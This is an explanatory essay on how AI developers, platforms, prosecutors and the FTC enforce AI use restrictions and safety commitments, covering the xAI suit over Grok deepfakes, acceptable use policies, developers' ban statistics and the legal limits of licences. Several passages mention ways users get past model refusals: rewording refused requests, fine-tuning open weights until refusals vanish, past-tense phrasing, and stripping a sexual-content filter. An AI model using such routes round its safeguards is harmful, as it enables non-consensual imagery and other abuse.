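# Private Enforcement of AI Safety Commitments: Its Risks and Public Remedies

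## Who enforces the limits on how AI is used

Companies that develop artificial intelligence publish rules on how people may use their models and make promises about how they will build, test and release them. A use restriction is a rule that forbids users to use a model for a stated purpose. "Safety commitment" is a broader term for any public promise about safety, whether it limits users or the developer. In most cases, the developer alone decides whether to act on a breach of either. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about how well this protects the public and what public authorities should do where it fails.

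### One breach and the parties who may act on it

In July 2026, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued a South Carolina man, Terry Harwood, in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had broken its terms of service by using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, reported that the company wanted damages and an order permanently barring Harwood from Grok. According to the complaint, as described in The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and kept rewording requests that Grok had refused. Harwood also faces criminal charges, and had not publicly answered xAI's claims when the suit became news.

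The developer is the enforcer closest to such a breach. It has a contract with the user, can keep a record of what the user typed, and can close the account without asking anyone.

If the user posts the image, the website that hosts it can take it down. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms that carry users' content to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, an intimate image published without consent. The host controls only its own site, so it cannot stop the user from making another image or posting the same one elsewhere.

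The person in the picture often has no contract with anybody involved. KQED reported that one plaintiff in a lawsuit against xAI alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her. She is not alleged to have used X, the social network that carries Grok. Such a person cannot suspend an account, but may be able to sue. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) covers a class action that accuses the developer of failing to build in safeguards. Suing the user who made the image is harder under federal law, because the right to sue that Congress created in 2022 covers real intimate images. The DEFIANCE Act would extend it to sexually explicit deepfakes, with damages of $150,000 or more, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push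 for House vote* (2026) reported in mid-November that it was still stalled in the House.

A prosecutor can bring criminal charges. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish an intimate image, real or AI-generated, without the subject's consent. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* (2026), announced what it believes to be the first conviction under the Act. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that the defendant, James Strahler, later received 15 years in prison for that offence and others. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, so a ban by any one developer would still have left him many other tools. But the offence is publication, so it doesn't cover a user who makes an image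 of an adult and shows it to nobody, while a developer's terms can forbid making the image.

The last enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which began enforcing the 48-hour removal rule on 19 May 2026. It also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests (FTC, 2026). A platform that fails to comply faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Prosecutors handle cases against the users who post the images.

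### Rules for users and promises about the developer's own conduct

A developer polices other people when it enforces a rule that limits users, like the one in the Harwood case. Developers also make promises that limit their own conduct, and they police themselves when they enforce those promises. One example is a safety framework, a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its own models.

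That changes who knows about a breach and who can respond to it. If a user breaks a rule on a developer's service, the developer may find the evidence in its own records and can cut the user off. But the evidence that a developer skipped a test it promised to run is inside the company, and outsiders can't respond by closing an account. A developer may also want to punish a user who embarrasses it, but it seldom has reason to publicize its own lapse.

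In both cases the developer wrote the rule and can usually rewrite it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, notes that OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies in January 2024 to make partnerships with militaries easier. Once the ban was gone, nobody had to decide whether to enforce it against such partnerships.

### The documents that bind users

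An acceptable use policy lists a developer's use restrictions. It binds users because the terms of service or a licence makes compliance a condition of use. For example, xAI's *Terms of Service* make access subject to the terms, which require users to follow the acceptable use policy. The policy in force since August 2026, published under the company's newer name, SpaceXSI (2026), prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons". An earlier version from xAI already prohibited pornographic likenesses of people.

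Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. All 30 policies forbid illegal content, 21 explicitly prohibit content that harms or sexually exploits children, and only seven mention weapons. Many of the policies also protect the developer's business. SpaceXSI's policy, for example, forbids users to build competing products with the service. Breaking this rule carries the same penalty as using the service to undress a stranger in an image, which is action against the account, up to termination.

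By 2024, governments had taken an interest in these policies, but mostly in getting companies to publish them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the United States government call for public reporting on appropriate and inappropriate uses. Klyman points out that neither requires a firm to enforce its policy. China's rules do require providers to act against users who engage in illegal activity, by warning them, limiting functions or ending the service.

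A responsible AI licence is for developers who want to share a model but restrict its use. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) proposed adding behavioural clauses to the licences under which developers release code and models. One sample clause bars the licensee from altering a person's likeness to damage that person's reputation. A licensee who breaks the clause could face a claim for breach of contract, infringement of intellectual property, or both. Contractor and colleagues presented licensing as a complement to legislation, which they expected to lag behind the technology.

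### Hosted models and open-weight models

How much a developer can do about a breach depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can inspect a user's request, block it, record it and trace it to an account. It can also change the service for everyone at once. In January 2026, for example, xAI announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. xAI did not need a court order or users' agreement to do this.

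An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the weights, anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The developer cannot see users' requests or recall the copies, and anyone with a copy can train the model further until it no longer refuses requests. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's study, 12 had released the weights of their main model under terms that restricted use. Klyman suggests that such developers may list more prohibitions partly because a prohibition is little burden to them when they often cannot enforce it against individuals. Other developers attach no use restrictions. For example, xAI released Grok-1, an early text model, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose.

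Companies that distribute or run other developers' models fall between these two arrangements. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lets a developer require each user to accept a licence and give contact details before downloading, as *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes. The developer then knows who downloaded the model but not what they do with it. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could watch for misuse much as the original developer would. But it may offer models from several developers, each with a different policy, and Klyman found little evidence that these companies had built the tools to enforce them all.

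### The steps available to an enforcer

A developer can enforce a use restriction through measures of increasing severity. The model can refuse a request, or a filter around it can block the request. The developer can warn the user, limit how many requests they make, suspend their account or close it permanently. It can also pass evidence to the authorities or sue.

| Step | Needs a court? | What remains of it once the weights are public |
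|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | No | Refusals trained into the model remain until someone trains them out; filters on the developer's servers no longer apply |
| Warning | No | Possible only if the developer can identify the user |
| Suspension | No | Nothing, since a downloaded copy needs no account |
| Termination | No | The developer can revoke the licence, but the copy keeps working |
| Report to the authorities | No | Possible, but the developer has no record of use to hand over |
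| Lawsuit | Yes | Possible, if the developer can find the user and a court upholds the licence |

Only the lawsuit needs a court, and developers rarely sue. In its complaint against Harwood, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material. It said the reports had led to at least 244 arrests. These are the company's own figures, but they give a rough idea of how much enforcement happens outside court. A private company made nearly all of these decisions, and no judge saw the evidence unless a report led to a prosecution.

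A developer that releases a model's weights loses most of the quick measures that a hosted developer relies on every day, and must rely mainly on the threat of a lawsuit instead. Contractor and colleagues expect that threat to have some effect on companies, whose lawyers review licences and avoid expensive litigation. An anonymous individual with a downloaded image generator has less to fear. The threat also depends on whether the licence is enforceable, and Henderson and Lemley (2024), a computer scientist and a law professor, doubt in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that courts would uphold many of these terms.

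Revoking a licence is a weak measure for the same reason. California's AI Transparency Act, as Henderson and Lemley describe it, requires developers to build systems that put a hidden marker in the content they generate. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the marker, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, but if it has its own copy of the weights, someone still has to enforce that requirement.

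### Discretion and the ways it can fail

Under discretionary private enforcement, a private party alone decides whether, when and against whom to apply a rule. xAI exercised this discretion when it suspended tens of thousands of accounts and chose to sue Harwood. Some discretion is useful, because a developer that punished every breach would also punish researchers who test a model's safeguards by trying to get past them. Klyman reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately in such cases.

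Discretion can go wrong in three ways. One is inconsistency, where an enforcer treats similar breaches differently. For example, a developer might ban a free user for making an image but only warn a paying user who made the same kind.

Strategic abuse is enforcing a rule to gain money, remove a rival or shift liability, against the rule's stated purpose. For example, a developer might use a safety rule to close a customer's account because the customer was building a competing product. Such accusations can be hard to settle because they depend on motive. After the influencer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexual images that she said Grok had made of her, the company sued her in Texas for breaching its terms on where users may bring claims. St. Clair called the Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). But a company may also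 enforce such terms simply because it wants its disputes heard in one place.

Neglect means that an enforcer does not act on breaches that cause serious harm because it gains too little from doing so. Almost all licences for open image generators such as Stable Diffusion prohibit sexual images of people who have not consented. Yet as of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued any of the many people who used the models to make such images. Cost may be one reason, but Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers doubted they would win, so the example only partly fits the definition.

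A public backstop is a law, regulator, court or right to sue that operates when private enforcement fails. The San Francisco City Attorney used one in August 2024 by suing the operators of websites that used modified open models to make fake nude images of people without their consent.

Public enforcers pick their cases too. In May 2026 the FTC (2026) said that 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude one, appeared to be breaking the law already and could face penalties, but it sent them warning letters. Prosecutors have limited resources, and experts told Michigan Public (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026) that cases involving AI-generated abuse are becoming harder to bring. Moving enforcement from a company to the state therefore keeps discretion but changes who holds it and who can review it. American courts seldom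 order prosecutors to bring a case, but prosecutors must prove in court any case they do bring, and voters or elected officials can replace those who choose badly. When a developer closes a user's account, the user can usually appeal only to that developer, if at all. Klyman cites a review of 14 developers in which only eight disclosed whether they allowed appeals.

There are three positions on who should have this discretion. The first is to leave enforcement to developers, on the grounds that they see misuse first and can stop it fastest. The second, which Henderson and Lemley defend, is to set the forbidden uses of AI by statute rather than in private terms. The third is to keep private enforcement but repair and supervise it, and to let public bodies or injured people step in when a developer fails to act.

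## The case for leaving enforcement to developers

Henderson and Lemley observe that AI developers tend to be optimistic about private enforcement when policymakers ask about misuse. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether openly released models could make AI systems less fair in fields such as health care, housing and criminal justice. Meta answered in part that the acceptable use policy for its open-weight language model Llama 2 prohibited specific high-risk uses.

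Llama 2 fits this argument poorly because Meta cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy. The argument is stronger for hosted models, where the developer is often the first outsider to learn of a breach and can stop it long before a court could hear the case. Private rules can also cover harmful uses that the law cannot. An enforcer that is free to overlook some breaches may also do less damage to useful work than one that must punish every breach.

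### What developers can see and how fast they can act

People who misuse a hosted model often type their plans into it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users posed as Americans on social media. They asked ChatGPT to edit internal work reports that explained how they meant to build believable Facebook accounts and keep backups. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write to its victims and to keep records of its workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could therefore see signs that some of the scammers had been trafficked, which the people they scammed could not see from the messages they received.

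Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a similar account of a hacking operation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It says public reporting links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the hackers had attacked, scouted or planned to attack, including government ministries and drone manufacturers. In another case it describes, hackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A developer that notices an attack can cut off the account within minutes, whereas no court could act within those three hours.

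A developer can act only on misuse it notices. The same report describes hackers who used a stolen access key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network only after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that people who misuse its products seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use several AI models, so a single developer may see only part of an operation.

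Developers can also change their rules quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that Anthropic published a new usage policy on 8 October 2026 and put it into force on 12 November. It was the fifth version since September 2023. One new section forbids manipulating the sources that search engines and AI systems use for answers, for example with networks of fake websites. The DEFIANCE Act, by contrast, was still stalled in the House in November, ten months after the Senate passed it. Developers can move faster partly because their policies, unlike bills, don't have to survive opponents' objections.

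The new policy makes enforcement faster too. The old text let Anthropic act if it learned that a user had broken the rules, but the new one lets it act if it only suspects a breach. Acting on suspicion stops some harm earlier, but it also punishes more people who did nothing wrong.

### Lawful uses that a government could not forbid

Some uses of AI are harmful but legal, and in the United States many of them have to stay legal because the First Amendment limits the government's power to forbid speech. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so a company can forbid such lies on its own service.

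Many developers have used this freedom. Of the 30 policies that Klyman studied, 26 explicitly prohibited false or misleading information, nine prohibited political content such as campaigning or lobbying, and four prohibited content related to eating disorders, such as material that promotes anorexia. Congress would struggle to ban most of this content outright.

That is a difficulty for Henderson and Lemley, who would have statutes restrict misuse instead of private terms. They accept that developers have even fewer tools against misuse if courts will not enforce their terms. A statute could make up for that loss where a government is allowed to ban the use, but where the use is protected speech, a private rule may be the only one possible.

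But a company that forbids lawful speech without a public decision can lift the ban the same way. Anthropic's old policy barred campaigns from using Claude to target individual voters based on personal data. The November version dropped that rule, as Rijo reported.

### Companies that obey without being sued

License restrictions can work even if the developer never goes to court. Like Contractor and colleagues, Klyman expects companies that license open-weight models to follow the restrictions because of the legal risk, and adds that most users have no interest in making prohibited content anyway. Henderson and Lemley's doubt that the terms would hold up in court may not matter much, because a cautious company lawyer has to allow for the chance that they would.

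This is a prediction about how lawyers behave, and Klyman does not measure how many companies comply. Klyman also doubts that the policies change the average individual user's behaviour much.

### What developers say they have achieved

Anthropic (2026) publishes totals every six months on its Transparency Hub web page. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from an earlier edition of the page, updated in January (Anthropic, 2026).

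| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. More than four-fifths of them came from matching uploaded files against known abuse images.

OpenAI mostly reports individual cases. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI described two influence operations linked to China, and in July the Cambodian scam network, but did not say how many accounts it had banned. It passed information on the scam network to the authorities. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two more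 influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI says it shared information on both with the authorities.

Google, by contrast, disclosed that it had taken no enforcement actions under its generative AI policy, according to Klyman's 2024 paper. That could mean that nobody had broken the policy, that Google had missed the breaches, or that it had seen them and not acted.

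Large totals are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many breaches the developer missed. Even if all 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned had broken a rule, that figure doesn't show what share of offenders it caught. The share would be about 92% if another million accounts broke the rules unnoticed, and about 10% if another 100 million did. xAI's count of suspended accounts has the same limitation.

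The eightfold rise in Anthropic's bans also does not show that enforcement improved eightfold. Anthropic may have had more users, more misuse or better detection, and one person can open many accounts. The total includes bans for dangerous uses and for other breaches of the company's terms, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

Appeals give a little evidence about the opposite mistake, wrongful bans. Anthropic reversed about 3% of the bans that users appealed in the second half of 2025 and about 11% in the first half of 2026. It may have made more errors as it banned more people, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. Users appealed fewer than 4% of bans in both periods, so the reversal rates cannot show how many bans were wrong overall.

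Case reports give more detail, but developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. One of the operations in OpenAI's June report had links to accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI itself, so the company had its own reasons to expose it.

It is also hard to tell how much harm a ban prevented. OpenAI concluded that neither of the June operations appeared to have gained much genuine engagement. It put the one linked to the false claims about the company in the lowest category of a scale of how far influence campaigns spread. The Russian operation in the October report reached Category 5, the highest of any operation OpenAI had disrupted. But according to Bot Mutiny, its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see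 them create campaign material with it, so losing ChatGPT may have been little more than an inconvenience.

### Why a developer might overlook a breach

Rules about a general-purpose tool will inevitably cover some uses that the rule-makers would not want to punish. Klyman cites Meta's policy for Llama 2, which banned uses that risk death or injury, including operating "heavy machinery", but did not define that term. If a robotics company used Llama 2 to turn transcribed speech into commands for a robot, Meta could plausibly claim a breach, even though language models are common in robotics research.

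Klyman also gives the example of drug policy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each prohibited content related to illicit substances, and Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, forbade content that seeks to buy or sell illegal drugs. Many social services practise harm reduction, which means reducing the dangers of drug use without insisting that people stop. A charity that used a chatbot to draft advice on avoiding an overdose could break the same rule as a dealer, but a developer that looks at the context can treat them differently.

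The words alone often don't show whether a text is harmful. Henderson and Lemley point out that a phishing email, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money, can look identical to a harmless one. Copyright owners, for comparison, overlook many infringements that do them no harm.

Klyman suggests that some developers may choose not to enforce their policies in areas like robotics and harm reduction, where violations could do good. But unannounced leniency is hard to reconcile with the argument that companies obey terms even when nobody sues. The robotics company's lawyers cannot know that Meta would overlook the breach, so they may advise against using Llama 2 at all, while a less careful competitor would use it anyway.

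Published exceptions avoid this problem. Customers can apply for adjusted safeguards through two programmes named in Anthropic's new policy, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Under the policy, an automatic block does not in itself mean that a user has broken a rule. The developer still exercises judgement, but customers can find out in advance how the rules apply to them.

### Whether competition and reputation keep developers honest

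Klyman objects mainly that developers write the rules without users or outside partners, and largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. More than 40 of the 127 restrictions in the study concern potentially illegal content, which Klyman attributes partly to fear of liability. Meta's Llama licences also require users to cover Meta against claims arising from their use of the model. Large customers may be able to negotiate looser terms, but individuals have to accept them as written. Anthropic once surveyed Americans about how a language model should behave and used the answers in training, but Klyman does not think such exercises give companies the legitimacy to decide how everyone may use a new technology.

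A rule adopted out of self-interest can still be a good one, such as a ban on fraud meant to avoid lawsuits. Self-interest is a stronger objection where the developer's risk differs from the public's. Klyman counted 26 policies that explicitly prohibited misinformation and 21 that explicitly prohibited child sexual abuse material. General bans on illegal content also cover abuse material, but Klyman takes the gap as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to an assessment of harm.

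Defenders of private enforcement can reply that the need to keep customers and a good reputation disciplines developers, and there is some evidence for this. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after a public backlash, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. No regulator had to require this. But the people affected were Anthropic's own users, who could complain as customers and take their business elsewhere. Someone who is not a customer but whose face appears in a fake image can do neither.

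Competition can also push developers towards weaker rules. Klyman suggests that some developers leave out use restrictions because a customer's cautious lawyers might otherwise recommend a different model. In July 2024 Meta began letting people use the outputs of Llama 3.1 to train other models, perhaps to gain market share. The old restriction had mainly protected Meta, so removing it probably helped the public, but the same commercial pressure could lead developers to remove restrictions that protect other people.

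Enforcement can be expensive as well. In its IPO filing, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It warned that tighter restrictions on them could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). A defender of private enforcement could take the warning as a sign that Anthropic is willing to give up the money, but the estimate also shows how much a developer could earn by not enforcing its rules.

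Better data could settle some of this. If concern for reputation makes developers enforce their rules, they should cut off a customer who spends millions about as often as a free user who commits the same breach. A developer could let an independent auditor check this by comparing penalties across customers who pay different amounts. With the developer's permission, researchers could also plant test breaches that harm only imaginary outsiders and have attracted no press coverage, then measure how many the developer catches. If it caught these as reliably as the kinds of misuse that make headlines, the argument from reputation would look much stronger. It would also help to know whether business customers leave a developer after it publicly fails to enforce its rules, and whether those who leave choose a stricter or more permissive competitor.

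## The case for replacing private terms with law

In a June 2025 *Indiana Law Journal* article on American law, Henderson and Lemley argue that courts often will not enforce licences, and that legislatures should write the rules on misuse instead. Cautious companies may still obey a licence because they fear that a court would enforce it. The article examines whether people who hand over something they do not own can still control what the recipient does with it. A dictionary publisher, for example, cannot stop readers from using a word they learned from the dictionary.

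### Whether a developer owns anything to license

Most software licences rest on copyright. A programmer owns the copyright in the code, so others need permission to copy it, and the programmer can attach conditions. Someone who copies the code and ignores the conditions infringes the copyright, even if they never agreed to the licence. An AI developer can use this method only if it owns a copyright in what it hands over, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that it does.

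The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author, which limits copyright claims to outputs, the text and images that a model produces. Its 2023 guidance gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The Office would not register the poem, because the system decides the rhymes, the words and the structure. If anyone has a claim to an output, it is probably the user, who may have written a creative prompt or reworked the result. Developers seldom claim outputs anyway. OpenAI's terms pass any rights in them to the user, and Google's terms for its Gemini models disclaim ownership. Anthropic passes on its rights only to users who comply with its terms, but that condition has little effect if Anthropic has no rights to pass on.

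Model weights have a similar problem. They are billions of numbers set by an automated training process. Developers choose the data and the training method, but nobody writes the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights work as a procedure for turning an input into an output. A developer could compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which copyright protects even though hardly anyone can read it. But object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote, and weights are not.

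A developer might instead claim copyright in its collection of training data. But most developers gather that data from websites they do not own, and taking nearly everything available involves little creative selection. The software that runs a model probably qualifies for copyright, but users can easily switch to another program that reads the same weights. Meta once sent copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

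A developer could also train a model to memorise text that the developer owns, and then argue that the weights contain a copy of it. This would be risky, because authors and publishers make the same argument when they sue AI developers. Two European courts have disagreed about it. The High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, finding that the weights of an image generator do not store or reproduce copyright works, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. A Munich court took the opposite view in a case against OpenAI over song lyrics, as The Decoder reported in *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. Both cases were about other people's works inside a model, so neither decided whether a developer owns copyright in the weights themselves.

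### Whether federal copyright law overrides the contract

A developer without a copyright can still sue a user for breach of contract. Contracts are easy to form online, since most American courts require only that the website give visitors reasonable notice of its terms. The larger obstacle is preemption. Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law rights equivalent to copyright.

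Courts usually decide whether a claim is equivalent to a copyright claim by looking for an "extra element" that makes it different in kind. They disagree about whether a contract supplies that element by itself, as the law firm Skadden explains in *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024). Federal appeals courts, known as circuits, each cover a region, so the result can depend on where a developer sues.

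Henderson and Lemley contrast two decisions. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit upheld a term, packaged with a database, that prohibited commercial use. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because a contract binds only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. On that view, copyright law almost never preempts a contract. In 2022, the Second Circuit held that copyright law did preempt a contract claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius, which did not own the lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court treated the claim as an attempt to control copying.

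Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect. Congress left things like facts and ideas unprotected so that everyone could use them, and letting a website restrict their use through its terms of service would defeat that purpose.

A second, broader kind of preemption bars state-law claims that would frustrate the aims of federal law. Judge William Alsup applied it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which the social network X sued a company that collected and sold public posts. Alsup ruled against X for three reasons. X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, so it had no right to keep others from copying them. Its terms would also have overridden fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and restricted material that Congress meant to leave free. The legal scholar Guy Rub welcomed the decision in a guest post on Eric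 Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, and noted that the broader approach let Alsup avoid a series of Ninth Circuit decisions that had refused to find contract claims preempted under the equivalence test.

Henderson and Lemley think a ban on training rival models is the term most likely to fail under these rules, because it restricts copying of material the developer does not own, much as Genius tried to do. A court might also reject such a ban on antitrust grounds. In 1990 an appeals court found a software licence unlawful because it barred the customer from competing for 99 years.

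A ban on impersonating real people is more likely to survive preemption, since it protects privacy and reputation. But some rules that sound responsible are mainly restrictions on copying. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once warned users that if they infringed someone else's intellectual property and this cost the company money, it would collect money from them. Henderson and Lemley think courts could easily find a claim under that term preempted.

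### What a newer ruling changes

In the most important recent case on preemption, Reddit sued Anthropic, an AI developer, in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that the company had collected users' posts without permission to train Claude. Reddit's claims included breach of contract and trespass. Anthropic moved the case to federal court and argued that copyright law preempted most of the claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025).

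In March 2026 the federal court held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claims and sent the case back to state court, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026). Judge Trina Thompson's earlier tentative order had relied on allegations that Anthropic broke Reddit's rules and exploited users' personal data without their consent, Bloomberg Law reported in *Reddit's Bid to Remand Anthropic Scraping Suit Has Tentative Nod* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) that user agreements had become more important as an independent ground for liability.

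The ruling counts against the view that contract claims like these will usually fail, but it decided only which court would hear the case and left open whether Anthropic had broken any terms. In August 2026 Anthropic argued preemption again, this time before a state judge in San Francisco, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

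Thompson's emphasis on personal data also fits the distinction between kinds of terms. A developer that sued a user over a fake nude image could cite the privacy of the person shown, but it would find it harder to cite privacy if it sued a competitor for copying its chatbot's answers.

Anthropic's position shows why developers may hesitate to test their own terms in court. Henderson and Lemley point out that developers collect training data from websites whose terms may forbid it, so they benefit when courts hold such terms preempted. But Anthropic's terms have forbidden customers from using its services to train competing models. If Anthropic wins its preemption argument against Reddit, a customer who breaks that rule could make the same argument against Anthropic.

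### Whom the developer can reach

Even an enforceable contract generally binds only the parties to it. Suppose A opens an account with a developer and accepts terms that forbid using the model's outputs to build a competing model. A then posts thousands of outputs on a public website. B, who has never visited the developer's site, finds them and trains a rival model on them. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation.

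The developer most wants to stop B, but B never agreed to the developer's terms and so hasn't breached them. If the developer owned copyright in the outputs, it could enforce that copyright against B, but it probably doesn't own any. Courts sometimes enforce restrictions attached to software against later users. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would help, because developers attach no such terms to the text their models produce.

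A accepted the terms but may not have broken them, because developers generally let users share outputs and A has not trained a model. The developer would have a better claim if A had worked with B and known what B was planning, though Henderson and Lemley think even that might not be enough.

Even if the developer won against A, it would have to prove how much money it lost because of the breach. The developer may have lost some customers to B's model, but B also used its own engineers and computers and data from elsewhere, so it would be hard to work out how much of the loss came from A's posts. In the Bright Data case, X failed to show that the copying had injured it at all, because it did not own the posts. A may also be an individual who cannot pay much, and an order against A would not remove the outputs from B's computers.

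The developer has a stronger case if B opens its own account and collects the outputs directly. B has then accepted the terms, so the developer can sue B for breach, although B will probably argue preemption.

The same gap affects terms that protect the public. People regularly re-upload open-weight models with the licence changed or missing. Someone who downloads one of these copies and uses it to make fake nude images may never have agreed to the original developer's rules. With ordinary open-source software, the programmer could still sue for copyright infringement.

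### Why hacking and trespass laws offer little help

Developers might turn to three other areas of law that do not depend on a contract. One is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical measures, such as passwords and encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. A developer could argue that its model's trained refusals are such a measure, and that a user who tricks the model into answering has bypassed it.

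Henderson and Lemley expect this argument to fail. The outputs and weights probably aren't copyrighted, and users can get past refusals by accident, for example by putting a request in the past tense. The Copyright Office has also concluded that bypassing a model's safeguards does not violate section 1201. A developer could reply that its refusals protect copyrighted text that the model has memorised, but it would then be admitting to the memorisation alleged by the authors and publishers suing it.

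A December 2025 ruling makes the DMCA look even weaker. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of ignoring robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages of a website to leave alone. The court held that the file does not effectively control access and compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign, as the lawyer Barry Sookman recounts in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (2025). A line in a developer's terms of service is not much more of a barrier than robots.txt.

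The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, once looked more promising. It punishes people who "exceed authorized access" to a computer, and for years many courts applied this to anyone who used a website in ways its owner had forbidden. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited this provision to people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them. It no longer covers people who misuse parts they are allowed to enter.

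Henderson and Lemley give the example of someone who downloads an image generator, removes its filter for sexual content and makes fake nude images. The developer gave that person the whole model, so removing the filter is misuse but probably not hacking. Some scholars argue that getting around trained refusals could count as entering a closed part of the model. Henderson and Lemley consider this a stretch, since the user may only have rephrased a question.

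Trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property, has a similar limit. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about unwanted emails, the California Supreme Court required proof of harm to the plaintiff's property or legal interest in it, and distraction by the emails' content was not enough. A competitor who sends a chatbot many questions may take business from the developer without damaging its servers. The law outside California is less settled. Reddit's trespass claim against Anthropic survived the preemption argument in March 2026, but Reddit must still prove the claim.

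The table applies these laws to A and B in the example.

| Developer's option | Against A, who accepted the terms | Against B, who found the outputs online |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Weak, because the developer probably owns no copyright in the outputs | Weak, for the same reason |
| Contract | Possible, if the terms forbid what A did and copyright law does not preempt the claim | None, because B agreed to nothing |
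| DMCA section 1201 | Weak, because A bypassed no access control | Weak, because the outputs were public |
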